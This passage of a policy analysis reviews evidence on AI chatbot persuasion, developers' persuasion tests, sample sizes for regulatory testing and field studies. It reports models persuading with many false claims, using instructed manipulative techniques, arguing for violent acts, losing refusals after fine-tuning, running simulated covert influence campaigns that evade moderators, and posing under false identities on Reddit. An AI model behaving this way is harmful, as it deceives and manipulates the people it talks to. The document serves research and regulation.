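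The last step is to ask participants again later. After one month, the 2025 researchers found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 in one round and from 9.0 to 3.8 in the other. The written message's effect had fallen less, from 6.1 to 3.0, so conversation had almost no advantage left over reading. The follow-up estimate for the written message is imprecise, but it suggests that an immediate measurement may exaggerate how much more persuasive a chatbot is than a written message.

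People who return for a follow-up may also differ from those who don't. About two thirds of participants in the policy debate experiments came back, and the rate was similar whether they had talked to an AI or a human.

### What made the chatbots more persuasive

The 2025 study varied four things that a developer or campaign can control: the model's size, its post-training, its instructions, and the information it had about the listener.

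The researchers measured model size by the computation used in training. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.1 to 2.1. The trend was clearest among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation themselves, using the same method for each. Size made no reliable difference among models that companies had fine-tuned with their own methods. GPT-4o's March 2025 version shifted opinions by 11.8 points, more than the larger GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1).

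Much of the difference between company models seems to come from post-training, in which a developer shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points that the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. A regulator therefore can't rely on a model's size to decide whether to test it, and a routine update can matter as much as a new model.

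The researchers also trained models directly for persuasion. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. Other models then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the predictor chose one to send. This method added 2.3 points on average to two open models, but 0.6 points to the companies' models. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most successful past conversations had no clear effect on persuasion.

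The researchers compared eight strategies for instructing the AI. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's own views. Giving the AI information about the listener added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. This is some reassurance for people who fear that AI will persuade mainly by exploiting personal details, although the models had a short profile of each person, not years of messages.

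### More claims, and more false ones

The successful methods all led the AI to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count 466,769 checkable claims and a version of it with web search to rate their accuracy. The ratings agreed fairly well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness among all the versions they tested, and 75 percent among the companies' models.

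Overall, 81 percent of claims counted as accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. The March 2025 version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version. The training that selected persuasive replies lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

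Combining the most effective methods gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. In those conversations the AI made about 22 claims, 30 percent of them inaccurate. Across all conversations, the average effect was 9.4 points, and the AI made about 6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate.

The researchers think the false claims were more likely a by-product of making so many claims than the cause of the persuasion. When they told one model to make up evidence, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that among versions that made the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were not more persuasive. But if false claims work about as well as true ones, a persuader loses no persuasive force by making them.

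The debating experiments support the same conclusion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. An audience that can't tell false claims from true ones won't penalise a persuader for inaccuracy, so any penalty has to come from outside the audience.

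### AI against well-paid experts

The human baseline depends on who the human persuaders are and how hard they try, so Hackenburg and colleagues spent heavily on them (see table).

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Preparation | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | £12 | £10 for the top tenth | None | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | Prizes up to £1,000, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 5.6 |
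| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | Prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | Prizes up to £1,000, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 | Prizes up to £1,000, plus about £10 per conversation | About 16 hours' paid research and 7 hours' practice in total | 4.1 |

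The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds. The debaters included four world champions. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations over their career. The bonus per conversation rose with the persuader's effect relative to the AI's, so persuaders had a financial incentive to catch up with the AI.

None of the individual persuaders clearly outperformed the AI. The researchers made 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects, using a method that pulls extreme estimates towards the group average. The highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average, but this method would understate the effect of an exceptionally persuasive person. Without the adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's average, but about 16 would be by chance if every persuader were exactly as good as the AI.

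During coaching, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener's opinion. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. After eight hours of coaching, they made 54 percent more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

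Limiting the AI's message length and speed worked much better. The debaters had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds per message, while the AI had averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

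This is stronger evidence for the importance of claims than the 2025 correlations, because the researchers assigned the restriction at random. But they changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants' ratings suggest that information mattered most. The restriction lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of enjoyment or of how well the AI understood them.

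The finding suggests that regulators could limit the length and speed of an AI's messages, which anyone with the logs can check without an opinion survey. This restriction cut the AI's effect by 4.2 points. But it would also slow down an AI that was giving accurate and useful information, and a persuader might make up for it by holding more conversations.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI, talking to a canvasser, or having a conversation about something unrelated. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The difference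 between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and their gifts were larger.

That result doesn't show that the AI would beat canvassers on a doorstep, where they could use their voice and presence. The sums were also tiny. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

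### How many people a test needs

The number of participants needed depends on how small a difference the test has to detect. Suppose a developer updates a chatbot and a regulator wants to know whether the new version is more persuasive. The regulator assigns one group to each version, and every participant rates their position on an issue before and after discussing it with the chatbot.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the ratings, 27 points in this example, and let ρ be the correlation between people's ratings before and after, which is 0.8. Using the first rating to predict the second removes a share ρ² of the variance, or 64 percent. The variance that remains is

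σ²(1 − ρ²) = 27² × 0.36 ≈ 262.

With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2 × 262/n). Under the usual 5 percent two-sided test, a result counts as significant if the difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Researchers usually also want 80 percent power, meaning that a real difference of the size they care about would produce a significant result four times in five. For that, the true difference δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

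n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²(1 − ρ²)/δ².

Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 4,100 people per group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 165. Without the first rating, it would take about 11,400 and 460. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the sample, so a regulator needs many more people for a small improvement in sensitivity.

Testing every update for a 1-point effect would therefore take about 8,200 people each time. At £12 an hour for 20 minutes each, paying them would cost about £33,000, which a large developer could easily afford. Recruiting enough people would be harder. Nine such tests would need nearly as many participants as the whole 2025 project, which reached its total of 76,977 by counting many of its 42,357 individuals more than once. Each test would also measure only the average effect of one version under one set of instructions. Detecting a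 1-point difference among teenagers would take another 4,100 teenagers per group.

A test with 165 people per group is cheap enough to run on every update, but an update that adds 1 point would produce a significant result only about 9 percent of the time. A developer could release five such updates in a row, making the chatbot 5 points more persuasive, and if each were tested only against the previous version, there would be about a 63 percent chance that none of the tests would detect anything. The regulator can avoid this by comparing every new version with the same old one, which the developer would have to keep running. The fifth test would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 5-point increase.

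A reasonable compromise might be to use small tests to detect jumps like the 3.5 points between the two versions of GPT-4o, which would take about 340 people per group, and to run a 1-point test once or twice a year. A small test that finds no jump should not count as proof that an update is harmless. To show with 80 percent power that an update adds less than 1 point, the regulator would again need about 4,100 people per group, even if the true difference were zero.

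The regulator could use fewer participants by having each one talk to both versions, in random order, but the first conversation may affect the second. If the old version has already persuaded someone, the new one has less room to shift their opinion when it makes the same case. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that this carryover doesn't bias the estimate if it is the same on average in both orders. If it isn't, the bias is half the difference in average carryover, so a 1-point difference would make two equally persuasive versions appear to differ by half a point.

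Liu and Zhang show that testing for carryover, and combining the two rounds if the test finds none, usually produces confidence intervals that are too narrow, because the test often misses a gap large enough to matter. They recommend arguing from the design that the gap should be small, and reporting how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Using a different issue for each conversation would support that argument. Participants in the debating experiments averaged nearly three conversations each, and the researchers checked that the AI's lead also appeared in people's first sessions, which no earlier conversation could have affected.

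## Reading the persuasion tests that AI developers run

Until regulators run experiments like these, anyone who wants to enforce a cap will depend on the tests that AI developers run on their own models. Developers publish the results in system cards or safety reports, which they release with a new model to describe its risks. A score means little unless the reader knows what the developer measured, what score would have counted as high, and what the developer had promised to do if the model scored that high.

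### Early tests of written arguments

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have firm opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote one claim for each side. For each claim, three people each wrote a supporting argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Claude models argued for the same claims under four prompts. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument, and rated the claim again. The score was the average change in rating.

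Each new generation of Claude scored higher than the one before. Claude 3 Opus, the best model at the time, scored slightly below the human writers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most readers either kept their rating or raised it by one point.

Anthropic averaged the results of the four prompts. The most persuasive prompt overall let the model make up facts and sources. A cap concerns how persuasive a system can be at most, so the best prompt's result matters more than the average. Researchers call the search for that maximum "elicitation".

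The control condition was also weak. Readers saw arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and barely changed their ratings, which is some evidence that they weren't answering at random. But someone who is certain about the freezing point of water might still change their rating on space exploration by a point just because a researcher asked twice. Anthropic set no threshold for the score, so a high score would have had no consequences.

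In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for deciding which models are safe enough to release. The framework rated four risks, including persuasion, as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high for persuasion would be about as persuasive as a successful candidate in a national election, and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI committed not to release a model that still rated high after safeguards.

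One of OpenAI's tests used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Raters read a post and a reply written by either a person or a model, then graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI then calculated how often a random model reply would score higher than a random human one. In December 2024, the figure for its o1 model was roughly 80 to 90 percent, and OpenAI rated o1 medium for persuasion.

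The raters were grading replies to someone else's post, so the test did not measure whether anyone's belief changed. The percentage is also relative to the human replies. If most of those persuaded nobody, a model could beat nine in ten of them and still persuade nobody.

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, in the framework's second version. A risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of covert influence operations.

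This reason is unrelated to how persuasive the models were, so the removal is no evidence that they were far from a high rating. It also shows that criteria designed for catastrophes fit the worry about a long reflection badly, since a slow decline in the quality of public debate might be irreversible without causing any deaths. After the change, OpenAI was no longer committed to holding back a model for being too persuasive.

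### A threshold in words and a threshold in numbers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took the opposite approach a few months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, Google's term for a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and if that would reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm.

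When a model reaches a critical level, Google conducts a safety case review before releasing it. This detailed analysis is meant to show that the company has made the risk manageable. Google does the review itself and can still release the model if it is satisfied with the analysis.

The definition contains no number, and an opinion-shift experiment can test only the part about whether a model changes beliefs. Whether those changes would cause severe harm depends on who uses the model, how many people they reach and what those people do next. Google could therefore find a large effect and still conclude that the model is below the level. In November 2025, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, still described the level as exploratory in March 2026.

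Shanghai AI Lab, working with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, set a numerical threshold, a "yellow line" at a 60 percent success rate. Their 2025 test of 8,913 participants measured this rate, which is the share of people a model moved, and a "shift value", which is how far people moved on the 10-point scale. Because the line applies to the success rate, a model that moves 65 percent of people by one point crosses it, while a model that moves 50 percent of people by five points does not. If nobody else moves, the second model's average effect is almost four times as large. A numerical threshold is easier to enforce, but this one could flag only the weaker persuader.

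### Google's experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues published the methods behind Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, along with many more results. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

In each study, about a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked for at least five turns to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive. The remaining third talked to the same model with the same kind of goal, but with instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.

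In the policy studies, people rated their support for a national policy. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky. In the health studies, they chose between two fictional supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that works quickly but leaves some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

The researchers counted changes of side and also strengthened views among people who were neutral or already leaned the favoured way. A view counted as strengthened if the person moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The table gives the share of eligible people in each group, calculated from the counts in the paper. The odds ratio is for the AI instructed to manipulate, relative to the cards.

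| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 |
| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 |
| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Strengthened, public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 |
| Strengthened, finance | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Strengthened, health | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 |

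Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was highly effective in finance, less effective in public policy and least effective in health. The odds ratios support that order, but they depend on the cards as much as on the AI. When instructed to manipulate, the AI strengthened the views of 59 percent of people in health and 49 percent in finance. Its odds ratio is close to 1 in health because the cards strengthened the views of 58 percent of people there, compared with 17 percent in finance.

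The researchers suggest this is likely because they presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which may have appealed to people more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. So the health result shows that Gemini 3 Pro was about as good as a set of one-sided testimonials at strengthening people's views, not that it was a weak persuader.

The model also seems to have performed worse in health. When given only a goal, it scored 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in public policy, and participants found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, the low score is partly due to a safeguard, and removing that safeguard might make the model more persuasive.

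Participants could also act on their views, but the effects on their actions were smaller. About 34 percent of people who read the policy cards signed a petition for the side the cards favoured, compared with 39 and 40 percent in the two AI groups. People saw a petition that matched their final opinion, so part of this difference reflects the larger number who ended up on the AI's side. In finance, 52 percent of the card group staked a real bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 60 and 62 percent of the AI groups. The AI made no clear difference to donations, requests for professional advice, or the number of people who gave up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement.

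Results also differed by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 were statistically significant, while most comparisons between the UK and the US were not. Indian participants were more likely to act on policy and health questions, although fewer of them became more convinced. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a reason to test a model wherever people will use it.

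That advice is sensible, but these comparisons are weaker evidence for it than they look. The researchers pooled the experimental groups before comparing countries, so a difference could mean that the AI is more persuasive in one country, or just that people there use rating scales differently or are more willing to sign petitions. A regulator would need the difference between the AI and control groups within each country to separate these explanations.

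### Manipulative techniques and whether they work

Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity, meaning how often the model tried to manipulate people, whether or not it succeeded. They looked for eight techniques, which they call manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning a group of people
- making someone doubt the sources around them
- making someone doubt their own perception
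- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second AI model read the public policy conversations and marked each reply that contained at least one cue. It found cues in 30.3 percent of replies when Gemini 3 Pro was told to use them, and in 8.8 percent when Gemini was given only a goal.

The reliability of these percentages depends on the AI judge. It was right on 95 percent of the clear examples that experts had labelled, but it agreed with human labels on only 57 percent of a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged. In a small sample of the hard cases, experts and laypeople also agreed with each other slightly less than expected by chance. The experts agreed with the AI judge a little more, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

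The same judge marked both sets of conversations, so the large gap between 8.8 and 30.3 percent is probably real. A legal limit on the rate itself would be much easier to dispute. If the law allowed cues in 10 percent of replies, a developer at 12 percent could reasonably argue that a different judge would have found 8 percent.

More manipulation did not reliably increase persuasion. In the policy conversations, the instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues, but 49 percent of people changed sides with the instructions and 46 percent without them. The difference is not statistically significant, though its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 9 percentage points, so a moderate effect is still possible.

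In some of the other studies, the instructions to manipulate did help. The share of people whose views were strengthened rose from 42 to 49 percent in finance, and the share who changed sides rose from 41 to 55 percent in health. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had validated the judge, so they can't show that extra cues caused these gains. Their conclusion that propensity does not consistently predict success is therefore based mostly on one topic, policy.

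Within those policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the AI's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These correlations may not reflect the techniques' effects. An AI might appeal to fear or guilt mainly when people resist, which would make those appeals look less effective than they are. The researchers also did not adjust for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance.

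Counting cues would also miss the most effective kind of persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which was giving people large numbers of factual claims, many of them wrong. None of the eight cues covers an invented statistic delivered in a calm tone. A developer could bring its cue count close to zero and still have a very persuasive and unreliable chatbot.

### Counting attempts

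Some topics are too dangerous for an experiment with human participants. An experiment on terrorism, for example, would involve trying to recruit the participants as terrorists and counting how many agreed. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, designed a test without human participants. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked models to persuade a user on 600 topics, from the merits of cake over pie to abducting people for ransom. The user was another AI model playing a person with an initial belief. A third model judged whether the persuader's messages contained an attempt to persuade.

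The score is the share of cases in which the model tries to persuade, whether or not the simulated user changes its answer. Kowal and colleagues give a good reason for this choice. An argument for joining a terrorist group might persuade no one in an ordinary sample but still persuade a few vulnerable people outside it, which would be enough to cause serious harm.

Every model argued for harmless opinions, and many also argued for harmful acts. GPT-4o-mini tried to convince the user to attack strangers in a crowd with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade the user in around 30 percent of cases on the worst topics. GPT-4o refused between 10 and 40 percent of the time on clearly harmful topics, but almost never refused after the researchers fine-tuned it to ignore its safeguards.

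Scores on this test can change quickly. Google began working on the problem after FAR.AI reported it, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 complied with requests to argue for extreme positions less often, by more than 50 percentage points. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, which FAR.AI published in February 2026, tested newer models. The GPT and Claude models had improved to what FAR.AI describes as near-zero compliance on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

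Google had judged this same model to be below its manipulation threshold three months earlier. The two findings are compatible, because Google tested how much the model could change people's beliefs and FAR.AI tested what it would agree to argue for. Either finding alone would give a misleading picture of the model. Google's manipulation research also leaves out topics that its policies forbid, such as terrorism, which King says the company tests separately.

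Counting attempts does not measure persuasive force, which is its main weakness as a basis for a cap. A model that refuses every request about terrorism might still change people's views on tax policy substantially. A small amount of extra training also removed GPT-4o's refusals, so a low score for a model as released may not hold after someone else modifies it.

### Simulated users in place of people

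Developers have a strong incentive to replace human participants with simulated users. Anthropic released three major models between the start of September and the middle of November 2026, and testing all three on the scale of Google's test would have taken about 30,000 people. Simulated users cost little, are available at any hour, and can't be harmed.

In FAR.AI's test, the simulated user only has to keep the conversation going, and nobody treats its opinions as evidence of what a person would believe. Its replies can still affect the result, though. Akbulut and colleagues ran their policy test again with simulated users, to whom they gave various levels of expertise and resistance. Here is how often Gemini 3 Pro's replies contained manipulative cues:

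| Instructions to the model | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Goal and instructions to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |

The order is the same in both columns, so simulated users may be good enough to show which of two setups is more manipulative. But the rates with simulated users are more than twice as high, so a limit based on conversations with people would be far too strict for a test with simulated users. Akbulut and colleagues think the gap is probably due to differences in how people and simulated users behave. They also mention that they could prompt the model more aggressively because there were no people to protect, which might explain some of the gap.

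A simulated user's change of opinion is much harder to justify as an estimate of a person's. Anthropic tried something similar in 2024, when it had models score the persuasiveness of arguments, but their scores did not correlate well with human results. It suggested that models might favour their own arguments, or be persuaded too easily because they tend to agree with whatever they read. Newer models may imitate people better, but a developer who wants to rely on simulated users should first show that they reproduce the results of human experiments, including on topics and models not used to tune the simulation.

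Human experiments are therefore the only one of these methods that measures persuasive force directly. Simulated users and cue counts are more useful for screening. A developer could run them on every version of a model and recruit people when the results change sharply. This screening would miss a model that became more persuasive without using more cues, so the developer would also have to run some human experiments on a fixed schedule, whatever the screening results.

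### The model reports of late 2026

The three largest American developers now treat persuasion very differently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section of about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, roughly twice as long as its section on cybersecurity. Most of it assesses the model against the critical capability level, and shorter parts cover elicitation and independent external testing.

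Manipulation gets less attention elsewhere in Google's report. The chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm, but none for manipulation. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels to its framework to catch less extreme risks sooner. Google assesses these levels in the report for weapons and for loss of control, but the only threshold in the headings under manipulation is the critical one. A regulator would want to know how far below that threshold a model is, and whether the gap is shrinking.

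Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, introduced a different kind of test, which measures how well the model can run influence campaigns. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the method, the model works with imitation social media tools and has to get past moderators and active opponents. One of the two scenarios is a fake grassroots campaign to suppress voting. Anthropic uses a version of the model with reduced safety training, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. This elicits the model's abilities better than Google's health studies did, where safety training may have lowered the score.

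Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that a version of the model with reduced safety training was better at running an influence campaign than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. In separate multi-turn tests of harmful requests, the released model handled requests for influence operations less well than Opus 5. The system card for Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), also has a section on malicious influence campaigns.

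A campaign test covers skills that a single conversation leaves out, such as planning, running many accounts and avoiding detection. These may matter more to a real influence operation than the quality of any one argument. But the campaign is simulated, so the score can't measure how many people would change their minds or stay home on election day. The score could support a rule against models that run covert campaigns well, but not a cap on persuasive force.

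OpenAI's reports have no persuasion category. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) assesses dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the high or critical threshold in all three. The safety and alignment chapters of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) have no heading for persuasion either. The closest tests check whether the model deceives users about its coding work or about a broken search tool. Such deception is a form of manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, but these tests don't measure how far a model can change someone's opinion on anything else.

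A regulator could not use these documents to tell which company's model is most persuasive, or whether any model exceeds a given cap. The quickest remedy may be for every developer to run the same experiment. Google has released the materials for its human studies, so other companies could repeat the studies on their own models. They would need to add a control group that discusses an unrelated subject, which Google's studies lacked.

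## Checking whether a test score predicts influence in ordinary life

Even if every developer ran the same well-designed experiment, the scores would describe people paid to talk to a chatbot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion works this way. Outside a study, people can ignore the chatbot. A regulator therefore has to choose whether to cap a system's tested capability, meaning how much it persuades people in an experiment, or its realised influence, meaning how much it persuades people who are free to ignore it.

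### From a laboratory effect to a whole electorate

For a chatbot to change someone's mind in ordinary life, the person has to start talking to it and stay long enough to hear its case. They also have to remember the case, and still believe it after hearing from the other side.

Few people agree to talk about politics with an AI in the first place. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 percent replied, and of those, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

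Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1,700 reply, and the chatbot moves those 1,700 by an average of 10 points, about as much as in a laboratory. The average shift among everyone texted is 0.17 points. If 40 percent of it lasts a month, as in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 0.07 points remain. The low reply rate shrinks the effect about sixtyfold, while replacing the AI with an elite debater in the laboratory would shrink it by less than half.

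This calculation may understate AI's influence relative to that of human volunteers, because people ignore volunteers' texts too. A chatbot can also make up for a low reply rate by contacting more people. These systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

### An eight-week field experiment

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions much closer to ordinary use. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions for eight weeks:

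- a custom-built chatbot that argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into such conversations.

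Kalla did not start out as a sceptic about laboratory effects. He co-wrote *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, in which chatbots outperformed campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. The open conversation had a large effect, so it is also hard to argue that he happened to pick a policy on which nobody would change their mind.

The stealth effect could well be zero. Its 95 percent interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.09 standard deviations if the three groups were equal in size and first ratings predicted later ones as well as in the earlier sample-size example. Even the top of that range is about a quarter of the open conversation's effect. The open conversation came last, so its effect had less time to fade. If it faded as GPT-4o's did in 2025, about 0.14 standard deviations would be left after a month, still four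 times the stealth effect.

A small average could mean that quiet arguments don't work, or that the topic rarely came up. If only one user in ten raised the policy, an average effect of 0.034 across everyone would mean 0.34 among those who did, which is almost as large as the effect of the open conversation. The distinction matters for a cap because a developer could easily make a chatbot bring up a subject more often, but couldn't easily make a weak argument strong.

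The experiment also leaves out several conditions under which stealth persuasion might work better. A developer could train a chatbot specifically for persuasion, or have it steer conversations towards the topic. Users might trust a chatbot more if they were emotionally attached to it, and eight weeks with a general assistant is weak evidence about years with a companion. The chatbot argued against views people already held. The first source someone consults might have much more influence on a question they have never considered, and a long reflection would probably raise many such questions.

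Even a 1-point effect could matter if it were real and widespread. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two large AI experiments, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, which can still matter a great deal in close races. A one-point shift in opinion on a policy question isn't equivalent to a one-point shift in votes, but few advertisers reach people every day for eight weeks. 虎嗅网 argues that if one AI system became the main gateway to search, shopping and political information, small effects could add up to great power for its owner.

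### The missing evidence of AI persuasion

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as powerful in the world as it is in experiments, the effects should be visible by now. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that and lost badly. If the advertisements had won over voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

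Foreign influence operations don't seem to have done much better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Many operations got no replies from other people, so they used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments are "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source by default. A canvasser on a doorstep or a stranger on social media has none of these advantages.

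The election evidence is weaker than it looks, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. An AI-generated video is also very different from a conversation, so its failure is little evidence about chatbots. The influence operations are better evidence, because the people running them had a strong incentive to try hard. But OpenAI could report only the operations it caught, and its first report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker.

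Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the laboratory results but argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, which he expects to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Generating text costs almost nothing, but a campaign would save only a quarter to a half of its money because it would still have to pay to reach people. David Rand, a researcher on chatbots and voters, likewise describes getting people to engage at all as a high bar in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

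### Reasons to expect more influence than the sceptics do

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Forethought), Linch (2026) mostly sides with the sceptics and guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. But Linch also thinks that experiments may understate what current models can do. In OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the Reddit forum itself, the accounts reached about the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. The accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

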